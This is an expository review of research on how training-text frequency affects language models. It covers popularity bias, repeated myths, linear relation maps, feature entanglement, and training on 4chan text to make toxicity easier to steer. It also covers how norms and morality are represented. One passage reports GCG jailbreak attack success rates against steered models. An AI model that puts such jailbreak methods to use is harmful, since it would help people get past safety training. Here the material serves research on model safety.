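With multiple-choice questions, researchers can vary how well known the wrong answers are without changing the question. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* with 22 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers chose three at a time based on their Wikipedia page views. The table gives accuracy in percent on 874 questions that require combining several facts.

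| Wrong options | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 44.9 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 29.3 |
| All more popular than the right answer | 45.5 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
| One very popular, two moderately popular | 40.3 | 34.8 | 27.3 | 26.1 |
| All less popular than the right answer | 44.9 | 41.8 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

Abdallah and colleagues conclude that models systematically favour popular options, but their table only modestly supports this. Accuracy fell by three to six points when one wrong option was much better known than the other two. When all three wrong options were more popular than the right answer, accuracy hardly changed or even rose. The researchers suggest that a famous name with no connection to the question is easy to rule out.

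They rely more on the correlation between answering correctly and the popularity of the chosen option, which averaged −0.86 in the version where every wrong option was more popular than the right one. In that version, every mistake is a more popular choice, even for a model that guesses at random, so the correlation doesn't measure a preference for popular options. Their finding that bias doesn't shrink with model size in the Qwen2.5 family rests largely on this correlation, so it has the same problem.

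They also report that 29% of the errors with popular wrong options occurred on questions the same model got right when the wrong options were obscure. But the four models in the table had nearly equal accuracy on the two versions, so they must have answered about as many questions correctly only with the popular options as only with the obscure ones.

The reported losses are larger for stronger models. With popular wrong options instead of random ones, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70.1% to 64.5% for o1-mini, a reasoning model. But Claude also reportedly picked one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time in this version, which is impossible if it picked the least popular option, the right answer, 58.7% of the time. The figures for Gemini and o1-mini conflict in the same way, so these results need checking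 and don't establish whether the effect persists in recent models.

### Falsehoods that many people repeat

A larger model may stop confusing Nokia with Google but still repeat a false claim that appears in thousands of documents. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones.

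Lin and colleagues chose many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 got them wrong, which exaggerates its weakness. The results are also five years old and come mostly from models without the post-training that assistants now receive, so they provide little evidence about current systems. But Lin and colleagues' explanation for the trend still matters. If people often write that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, a model that predicts human text better will reproduce the claim more reliably.

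The two kinds of error therefore respond differently to better training. Naming Google as the owner of Bell Labs is usually a bad prediction of how the sentence continues, so training on text that gives the owner should correct it. Repeating a popular myth, however, can be a good prediction of what people write, and pretraining rewards that prediction whether or not the claim is true. Using a larger model or training for longer does not change this.

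### When the training text disagrees

The more common of two conflicting claims need not win every time, because a model's prediction also depends on what kind of text it seems to be continuing. An ideal predictor would average over the possible sources s:

P(claim | prompt) = Σ P(claim | s) × P(s | prompt)

Suppose that 900 forum posts state that Dante was born in Ravenna, where he in fact died, and 100 encyclopedia articles correctly name Florence. If the prompt gives no hint of its source, the predictor answers Ravenna with 90% probability. If the prompt's wording is 50 times as common in encyclopedias as in forum posts, the same counts give odds of 100 × 50 to 900 in favour of Florence, a probability of about 85%.

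A false claim is most likely to prevail when people repeat the same version of it. If the 900 posts named twelve different cities, 75 times each, Florence would be the most probable single answer even without any hint of the source, because it would have 100 mentions and every other city only 75.

This calculation assumes that the model has learned every claim and which sources make it. Real models learn rare claims poorly, so they may not have learned the true answer at all. The special token helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models learn the useful biographies, which is some evidence that source markers matter. But the filler text described other people and did not contradict those biographies, so the experiment did not test which of two conflicting claims a model would repeat.

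Fine-tuning on the right answer doesn't fully make up for low pretraining counts either. Kang and Choi fine-tuned their models on 70% of the facts, and the models still learned those facts less well if the subject and answer rarely appeared together in the Pile. Removing the half of the fine-tuning examples with the strongest co-occurrence helped GPT-J learn the rare facts but made it worse on the common ones, and made no clear difference on facts outside the fine-tuning set.

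An honest assistant should give the true answer where it has learned one, even if a false answer is more common, and admit uncertainty where it has not. Abdallah and colleagues tested something close to admitting uncertainty by removing the right answer from the choices and adding "None of the above". On average, the models chose this option 11% of the time and the most famous name 34%. The other 55% went to the two least popular names, about 27% each, so the models avoided "None of the above" much more strongly than they favoured the famous name.

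## How frequency shapes the way a concept is represented

The evidence so far comes mostly from models' answers. Frequency also affects a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. If a concept has a clear form there, researchers can detect it and sometimes change it. Several groups have asked whether a concept develops such a form only after it has appeared often enough in the training text.

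### Directions and linear maps

A concept has a linear representation if it corresponds to a direction in the activations. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer computes only two numbers per token and that "is a poet" corresponds to the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). A probe for this concept multiplies an activation h by w, adds a constant and checks the sign:

score = w · h − 1

If the activation at "Dante" is (2, 1), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1, and the probe classifies Dante as a poet. If the activation at "Giotto" is (1, −1), the score is −1.2, and the probe classifies Giotto as not a poet. Adding 3w to Giotto's activation, which researchers call steering, raises the score to 1.8, and the model may then write about him as if he were a poet. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and researchers find w by training the probe on labelled examples.

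A relation such as "plays the instrument" needs more than one direction, because different musicians have different answers. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a single linear map that turns any subject's activation into the activation for its answer. This map, a linear relational embedding (LRE), has the form

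F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and c is the rest of the prompt. F is the model's computation from that layer to its final activation, which it uses to predict the next token. For "Miles Davis plays the", that token is "trumpet". The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician.

To estimate them, the researchers take eight examples of the relation. For each one they compute the Jacobian J, a table of how much each number in the output changes when each number in s changes slightly. Close to example i,

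F(s, c) ≈ F(sᵢ, cᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. This linear approximation understates how much the output varies between subjects, so the researchers multiply W by a constant, usually above 1. An LRE comes from the model's own computation, so it avoids a problem with probes, which can learn a task from their labelled examples even if the model never did.

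Two scores measure how good the map is. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same next token. Causality measures whether running the map backwards can change the model's answer. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, the researchers take the final activation o′ that it produces for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, and the final activation o that it produces for Davis. They then calculate the change to Davis's activation that should turn one into the other:

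Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, the method uses an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest components of W. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top answer.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J, and found faithfulness above 60% for almost half of them. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method they tried exceeded 6%, although GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies. A model can therefore know a fact without representing it in this linear form. The researchers suspect that when the answers are names of people or companies, there are too many possible answers for one layer to encode linearly.

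### A threshold for linear relations

Merullo and colleagues tested whether frequency explains why only some relations are linear. They took 25 factual relations from Hernandez's set and fitted LREs in GPT-J and in eight checkpoints each of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. For each relation, they averaged the co-occurrence counts of its subjects and objects up to that point in training. They measured linearity mainly by causality, because a model that gives the same answer to everything can score high on faithfulness without having learned the relation.

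Average subject-object co-occurrence correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Merullo and colleagues regarded a relation as nearly linear if its causality was above 0.9. On average, relations reached this level once their subjects and objects appeared together in the pretraining data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

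The thresholds held at every stage of training. If a relation had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens, the model very probably already had a good linear map for it, with nearly two trillion tokens of training left. The higher threshold for OLMo-1B suggests that small models need more exposures, but Merullo and colleagues note that three models are too few to establish this.

Some relations became linear below the threshold, and a model can also recall facts without a good linear map. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five solved examples, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. Causality can also be higher than accuracy. At one point in training, causality was 65% for foods and their countries of origin, while accuracy was 42%. By the end of training,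 the two scores differed by 11 percentage points on average.

These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't measure how many documents a model needs to learn a single fact. A few very common pairs could raise a relation's average above 1,000 even if most of its pairs are rare. But a causality score above 0.9 means that the edits work for nearly all the tested pairs, so the model presumably learned a map mostly from the common pairs and uses it for the rarer ones too.

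Merullo and colleagues did not retrain any model on altered text, and they make no causal claim. Common relations also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the number of possible answers. In their set, relations between countries and their languages or largest cities are common and have fairly few possible answers, while relations between people and their parents are rare and have very many. Hernandez's explanation, that a large number of possible answers prevents a linear map, could account for part of the correlation.

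### Estimating frequency from a representation

Merullo and colleagues also used the faithfulness and causality scores to predict corpus frequencies, along with the probability the model gave to the right answer and the model's accuracy. They first tested the predictor within a single model, on relations they had left out of the predictor's training, before transferring it between OLMo and GPT-J.

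Within OLMo-7B, about 70% of the estimated counts for an object's name were within a factor of ten of the true count. The typical estimate was off by a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 when the predictor used only the probability and accuracy. The most useful input was a strict measure of causality that counts an edit only if the target becomes the top answer. Shuffling its values lowered the share of good estimates by about 15 percentage points.

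For the joint frequency of subject and object, guessing the average again did almost as well as the predictor, because the joint counts vary little. The predictor is therefore more useful for object frequency, even though joint frequency correlates more strongly with causality.

### What a subject brings to mind

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the link with co-occurrence as a boundary condition on when linear representations arise. Newer results suggest that frequency is only part of that condition. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues fitted LREs for 28 relations in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for people's fathers to 87.5% for countries' capitals. The table gives the rank correlation between faithfulness and several possible predictors.

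| Predictor | Correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the subject | 0.14 |
| Share of the subject's documents that mention the object | 0.45 |
| Co-occurrence of subject and object | 0.46 |
| Frequency of the object | 0.57 |
| How strongly the subject alone brings the answer to mind | 0.74 |

For the last measure, the researchers put each subject into the phrase "[subject] is known for" and used Jacobians to read out which words the model was ready to produce. They checked how high the answer to the relation ranked among those words. This measure doesn't use the relation itself. It rises to 0.78 after adjusting for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer's first token is.

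Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a linear map works when the subject's activation already contains the answer prominently, as with a country and its capital, but rarely with an actor and his father. Frequency could still play a role, because a model can only learn what a subject is known for from its training text. But if frequency explained everything, the share of a subject's documents that mention the object should have been a good predictor, and it did no better than the raw count.

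The correlation of 0.46 isn't directly comparable to the 0.82 from Merullo and colleagues. Rohweder and colleagues measured faithfulness instead of causality, and only in a finished model. Merullo and colleagues appear to have pooled their checkpoints, and the early ones, with low counts and low causality, would strengthen the correlation. Faithfulness is also the weaker measure. When asked where a person studied, OLMo 3 answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always outputs this word looks faithful. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) gives the same warning about default answers.

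The maps may also not be specific to single relations. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and combined the constant part of the capital map with the subject-dependent part of the largest-city map. The combined map named 12 capitals correctly, as many as the original capital map. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) compressed collections of such maps with little loss of accuracy, which also suggests that relations share a great deal. If a rare relation can use part of a common one's map, counting only the rare relation's pairs understates how much relevant text the model has seen.

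### Concepts that have no subject and object

Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations out of their main analysis. They point out that models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't map to "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris". When they tested eight commonsense relations in an appendix, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality fell to 0.42.

The relation between frequency and linearity may be weaker for such concepts, or the counts may measure their frequency less accurately. For example, one of the eight relations links a task to the person who does it, and a search for "researching history" together with "historian" misses most of the text from which a model could learn what historians do. Counting "coconut" with "brown" is probably more accurate. Merullo and colleagues advise against treating the two families of relations alike.

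A concept such as toxicity is even harder to count. Insults and slurs are toxic but rarely contain the word "toxic", and there is no pair of names to search for. It is more practical to control how much toxic text goes into the corpus and then examine the model.

### Why rarer concepts overlap more

There is a theoretical reason to expect common concepts to have cleaner representations. The signal-to-noise account of recall assumed that a model has more concepts than dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. In the notation of Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a simple reading of feature i gives

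‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ

where fᵢ is the feature's true value, wᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. Overlap also gives steering side effects. If two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.8, moving an activation ten units along one of them moves it eight units along the other.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, defined the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

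Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

The vectors v have length 1, so a feature at right angles to all the others has an entanglement of 0, and one that points in the same direction as another has an entanglement of 1. So does one that points in exactly the opposite direction, because the measure takes the absolute value.

Researchers tested how the entanglement of features depends on frequency in a small transformer with four layers and four dimensions. Its training data came from three artificial processes that each produced four distinct sequences of symbols, for a total of 12 features. When 12 directions share four dimensions, the most entangled one must have an entanglement score of at least 0.43. They then reduced the amount of data from one process and trained the model ten times at each level.

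Most features had an entanglement of around 0.8, so training did not find the best possible arrangement. The features from the rare process were more entangled, but as their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward the average of the others. The experiment changed only the amount of data, so it is good causal evidence, but about a model that hardly resembles one trained on the web.

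Results on ordinary English words support the same conclusion. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that different models represent frequent words more similarly than rare ones, and that the noise is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of frequency. A word 100 times as common would then have about a tenth of the noise. The paper measures agreement between models, which is related to entanglement but distinct from it.

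Overlap can also be useful. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. Words that often occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", received overlapping directions, and each helped the network to reconstruct the other. Unlike Li's artificial sequences, toxic text has such connections, because toxicity goes along with anger, swearing and mentions of certain groups of people. A model may predict text better if the directions for these concepts overlap, even though a developer who wants to steer only toxicity would prefer them separate.

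### Adding 4chan to the training text

Li and colleagues then trained versions of a real language model, OLMo-1B, on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which they treated as clean text, plus posts from the internet forum 4chan, which they treated as toxic. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25% in steps of five points and trained two models for each share. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that any harm could not come from having less clean text.

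To measure how clearly each model represented toxicity, the researchers used ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups that people have labelled as toxic or not. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head in OLMo-1B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They used 8,960 statements and kept a fifth for testing. Average probe accuracy was higher with 25% 4chan text than with none. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points.

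An average gain of about one point is small. Li and colleagues put more weight on the best heads, because steering uses only those. The model trained on 4chan had more heads with high accuracy. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words in that model, compared with 6 in the other. When the researchers asked the models whether a statement was toxic, accuracy also improved as the share of 4chan text rose.

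The confidence interval covers variation between attention heads, which are not independent within one model. It gives little indication of how much the gain would vary between training runs. The models with more 4chan text also trained on up to 28% more text overall, which may have contributed to the gain. Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in OLMo-1B. A more accurate probe is consistent with the concept having become less entangled, but a probe can improve while its direction still overlaps with others.

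### More toxic before steering, less toxic after

The researchers next gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw out toxic continuations. The Perspective API, an automated service, rated the output from 0 to 100. The researchers steered the models with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of selected heads along the probe's direction as the model generates text. They used the 30 most accurate heads and tried three steering strengths.

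The table compares the models trained on data with 0% and 10% 4chan text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise indicates damage to its general ability.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 0% | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
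| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but after each treatment it was less toxic than the clean model given the same one. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then increased again but stayed below the clean model's. DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, showed a similar pattern, with its best results at 10 to 15%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, benefited much less.

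The 4chan model's advantage is smaller when the damage to general ability is held equal. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model lead to nearly the same loss (2.88 and 2.85). At those settings, the 4chan model scores 8.2 on ToxiGen against the clean model's 19.8, but it does slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. At weak steering, the losses are also nearly equal, and the 4chan model is ahead on both sets. The evidence for adding toxic text is therefore strongest for weak steering. At the two higher strengths, the loss rises about twice as much in the 4chan model. A less entangled direction should have fewer side effects, but the same setting may push the activations further in that model.

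Testing on ToxiGen may also favour the 4chan model. Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen, and if they took the steering directions from those probes, they had already fitted the method to this kind of text before the test.

They also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for text strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests for both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With so few requests, the 7.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

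Evidence from other concepts supports the proposed link between a clear representation and easy steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how directly a concept can be read from a model's activations. Across 24 concept families and five models, this measure correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. The comparison used models that were already trained, so it doesn't show that adding training text would make a concept easier to steer.

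### A clearer concept and a stronger habit

Repeating a fact in the pretraining data usually gives the model a clearer representation of it and makes the model more likely to produce it, and developers want both effects. Text that repeats Dante's birthplace, for example, makes the model more likely to answer "Florence". Toxic text makes it easier to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones, but it also makes the base model write more toxic statements. Adding it helps only if a later step uses that distinction to suppress the toxic output, and without that step it just makes the model worse.

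A model's output doesn't always match what it represents. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the same sentence. The true answer was the model's top prediction only 2% of the time. The linear map for the relation, applied to the activation at the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer 54% of the time. Inference-time intervention relies on a similar separation, since it uses information already in the activations to change the output.

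Harmful text may not be worth including in pretraining when it teaches dangerous knowledge, because learning that knowledge more clearly makes the model more dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering text related to biological threats out of pretraining produced models that lacked the knowledge and were hard to retrain for misuse. It also reports that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. The paper speculates that bad data can help only with propensities that don't require precise knowledge, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

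Li's models were also very small, and they trained on about a hundredth as much text as OLMo-7B. A larger model has more dimensions, so it may represent toxicity clearly with a much smaller share of toxic text, or with the amount left in a filtered corpus. Li and colleagues regard 10% as the best share only for their own setup and advise developers to run experiments to find the best share for theirs. Even a 5% share is roughly a billion tokens of forum posts, so the result can't be compared directly with Merullo's thresholds of a few thousand co-occurrences.

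All the toxic text came from 4chan, which has its own slang, format and favourite targets. The probes worked better on ToxiGen, which doesn't look like 4chan, so the models must have learned more than the forum's style. But Li and colleagues didn't test whether other kinds of toxic text, such as polite prejudice or threats in private messages, would have the same effect. They also didn't add text that discusses toxicity without being toxic, such as moderation guidelines or essays about hate speech. Such text might help the model represent the concept more clearly without making it more likely to produce toxic text. The nearest comparison in their study is INST, an earlier method that labels each training document as toxic or non-toxic, then prompts the trained model for non-toxic text. On clean data, INST lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but left the Real Toxicity Prompts score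 almost unchanged, at 30.1.

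## What it means for a norm to be frequent in text

Developers teach an assistant to be harmless mostly after pretraining, with far fewer examples than the pretraining corpus contains. Whether that is enough may depend on what the base model has already learned. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained base models from the GPT-4 family on labels from a much weaker model. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap between the weak model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. They argue that the weak model only has to bring out what the strong model already knows. If the same holds for harmlessness, it matters whether pretraining makes harmlessness as clear to a model as a common fact.

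The results were weakest on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to harmlessness. The strong model did better there when the researchers first trained it on the answers without the preferences, which raised the share of the gap it closed by roughly 10 to 20%. Training on more text of the relevant kind seems to have made the ability easier to bring out, although some of the answers came from people or stronger models and may have contained clues to people's preferences. Burns and colleagues also warn that GPT-4's pretraining text probably contained examples of many of their tasks, which would make their results look too good.

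### Five counts for one norm

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often the norm "do not help someone hurt others" occurs in a pretraining corpus. The researcher could count texts that mention the norm, endorse it, show someone following it, show an AI assistant following it, or show someone breaking it. The table sorts six invented sentences into these categories.

| Sentence | Names it | Endorses it | Follows it | Follows it as an AI | Breaks it |
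|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seminar discussed whether it is ever right to help someone hurt others. | Yes | | | | |
| Never help a violent man find his wife. | Yes | Yes | | | |
| The clerk looked at his fists and told him she had no record of his wife. | | | Yes | | |
| He asked the chatbot for his wife's new address so that he could make her pay, and it refused. | | | Yes | Yes | |
| The porter took the money and wrote down her room number. | | | | | Yes |
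| Dante put Guido da Montefeltro in hell for telling a pope how to trick his enemies. | | Yes | | | Yes |

A search for "help someone hurt others" finds only the sentence about the seminar, which takes no side. The clerk follows the norm, but her sentence uses none of its words, and a reader has to know what the fists mean. She also seems to be lying, so in the same sentence she breaks a norm of honesty. Guido is punished for helping the pope do harm, which implies that helping was wrong, but the sentence never states the rule.

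Facts are easier to count than norms because a pair of names narrows the search. Kandpal and colleagues found that about a third of the documents containing both names had enough information to answer the question. The examples of the clerk, the porter and Guido share no such pair of names.

Broken norms also differ from false statements. A statement that Dante was born in Ravenna competes with statements that he was born in Florence. The porter's behaviour doesn't contradict the norm in this way, and if the story later tells what happened to the woman, it teaches a reader why the norm exists. But the story also makes it slightly more probable that the next porter in a story takes the money. Subtracting the cases where a norm is broken from those where it is followed would therefore give a misleading total.

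It is unclear how much a model learns about a norm from seeing other people break it. In *NormGym* (2026), language-model agents trying to work out the norms of an unfamiliar community learned from their own violations but not from what other agents did. Those agents learned through interaction, however, so the result may not apply to pretraining, which changes a model's parameters over far more examples.

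Much of the evidence for a norm never reaches a corpus. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that people often leave norms partly unstated and enforce them through silence, avoidance or exclusion. Online communities often remove an offending post without explaining why, so a later copy of the site contains neither the post nor the objection. Nobody writes about the many clerks who were never approached by a violent man. Breaches make better stories, so text probably overrepresents them relative to how often they happen.

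The researcher must also decide which cases the norm covers. Dante has one birthplace, but people disagree about whether selling a kitchen knife or teaching chemistry can count as helping someone hurt others. A language model could label a sample of documents on all five counts, much as *NanoKnow* used one to check whether a document answered a question. The labels would depend on how well that model understands the norm.

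### Recognising harm and refusing to help

Recognition is the ability to tell that a request would help someone hurt others, and disposition is the tendency to turn the request down. A novelist can write convincing murderers with recognition alone. A base model may also have recognition without the disposition, because it has to predict what both clerks and porters do.

If frequency determined how well a model recognizes norms, all five kinds of text should help. A model would judge a norm more accurately if many texts in its corpus discussed, followed or broke it, and badly if few did. Whether those texts approved of the norm would matter little.

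If frequency determined how a model tends to behave, the ratio of examples that follow the norm to examples that break it would matter more than their total. Suppose clerks and porters in the corpus refuse to help in 3,000 stories and agree in 1,000. A model that reproduces these proportions refuses 75% of the time when it continues such a story. Doubling both numbers gives the model more chances to learn the concept but leaves the refusal rate at 75%.

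The character's role would matter too. If AI assistants in the same corpus refuse in 40 stories and agree in 60, the model would refuse 40% of the time when writing as an assistant, even though refusals make up 74% of all the stories. The few texts about AI would affect the model's behavior as an assistant more than the many texts about people. This calculation assumes that the model keeps the roles apart and ignores everything else in the prompt, which is probably not quite true. Adding text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the pretraining data could test the effect of role.

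Recognizing harm and refusing harmful requests can also be separate in a finished assistant. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three open chat models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Detecting a clear concept of harm in a model's activations is therefore evidence that the model recognizes harm, but not that it will refuse. Similarly, in the experiment with 4chan text, the added posts made toxicity easier to detect but also made the base model more toxic.

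### Moral directions in language models

*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of how language models represent right and wrong. The researchers put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and used BERT, a fill-in-the-blank model, to compute a vector for each verb. They then found the direction m along which these vectors varied most. To score a phrase, they multiplied its vector by m and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1, with "kill people" at −1. The direction accounted for only about 26% of the variation among the vectors, but the scores correlated well with people's judgements. The scores also reflected some peculiarities of the training text or the method. For example, having a gun scored negatively across different contexts, while people's opinions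 varied.

Schramowski's team found the direction in a version of BERT that had been trained further to represent whole sentences, so it did not come from pretraining alone. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, showed how much this further training matters with XLM-R, a multilingual model. When they averaged its word vectors, its scores for English correlated at −0.30 with human ratings. After training on pairs of sentences labelled for whether one implies the other, the correlation was 0.86. That training contained no moral ratings, so it probably made existing information easier to read. This fits the idea that a little training on something else can bring out a concept, but it also shows that a concept may be hard to find in a base model.

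Hämmerl and colleagues also compared languages, which gives a rough test of frequency. The table shows the correlation with human ratings for XLM-R and for single-language models, all after the sentence training.

| Language | XLM-R | Single-language model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chinese | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| German | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Arabic | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Czech | 0.74 | 0.81 |

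XLM-R did worst in Arabic and Czech, the languages with the least text in its corpus (5.4 and 4.4 gigabytes). The Czech model, trained on 80 gigabytes, did better than XLM-R, as expected if frequency matters. But the Arabic model, trained on 24 gigabytes, did no better than XLM-R. The human ratings were also a poor standard for these two languages, because the survey did not specifically include Arabic or Czech speakers. The amount of text in a language is also a very indirect measure of how often that text mentions any particular norm.

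More recently, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found finer distinctions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, which studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half their instruction-tuned versions. They used moral foundations theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they took the models' average activation on scenarios about it and subtracted the average on other scenarios. This gives a direction for any two sets of texts, even unrelated ones, so they tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. The directions separated the posts, and adding them to the activations shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways.

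The base models already had this structure, and post-training changed parts of it. Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the structure emerges from pretraining, but they did not test whether foundations that come up more often have clearer directions. They sampled 50,000 web documents to find which passages activate particular features, and used those passages to describe the features, not to count how common each foundation is.

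### One mechanism for theft and bad manners

A direction that separates moral from immoral phrases might respond to morality, to good and bad conduct of any kind, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. One group of pairs differed morally, a second differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing which group each belonged to, and 227 pairs passed.

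For each model, the researchers had already identified the ten attention heads that seemed most specific to moral judgement. They did this by copying a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measuring how much the model's answer changed. On the new pairs, they calculated what share of the total effect these ten heads accounted for.

The models use the same heads to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. If the heads served morality alone, their share should have been larger for moral pairs than for pairs about manners or prudence. Instead, the share was the same for both when the prompt contained the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07) and slightly smaller for moral pairs without it (0.90). The heads still clearly matter for moral verdicts. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics test, removing them took away 37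 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

The models can still tell these apart. When asked what a phrase is "a matter of", they favoured the annotators' answer 81 to 92% of the time. Removing the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts in seven of the eight models where this was tried, though only by 2 to 11%. So the separate foundations that Yu and colleagues found can exist alongside a shared mechanism for reaching a verdict.

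Liga and colleagues did not measure corpus frequencies, but their result complicates any count. If a model uses the same heads to judge cruelty and table manners, text about restaurant etiquette and warnings about bad investments may help train the mechanism it uses to recognise harm. A count of moral text alone would then be too low, much as a count of one relation is too low if the model also uses another relation's linear map for it. Many of the features they had found earlier responded mostly to the word "morally", so searching activations for morality can pick out the word instead of the concept, as searching a corpus can.

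### Norms in ninety societies

The same norm can be common in text about one society and rare in text about another, so comparing societies might reveal an effect of frequency. For the familiar case of the United States, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predicted everyday norms better than nearly all individual people. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, found that English models of the time predicted moral views across 55 countries less well than English-speaking norms. Training on the survey data improved predictions for other countries but worsened those for English norms.

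Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested whether this still holds for GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models estimated how people in 90 societies rate 150 scenarios, such as laughing at a funeral, which more than 25,000 people had rated in a survey. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the survey ratings did. For the average scenario, the correlation between estimated and surveyed differences between societies was only 0.23 to 0.33.

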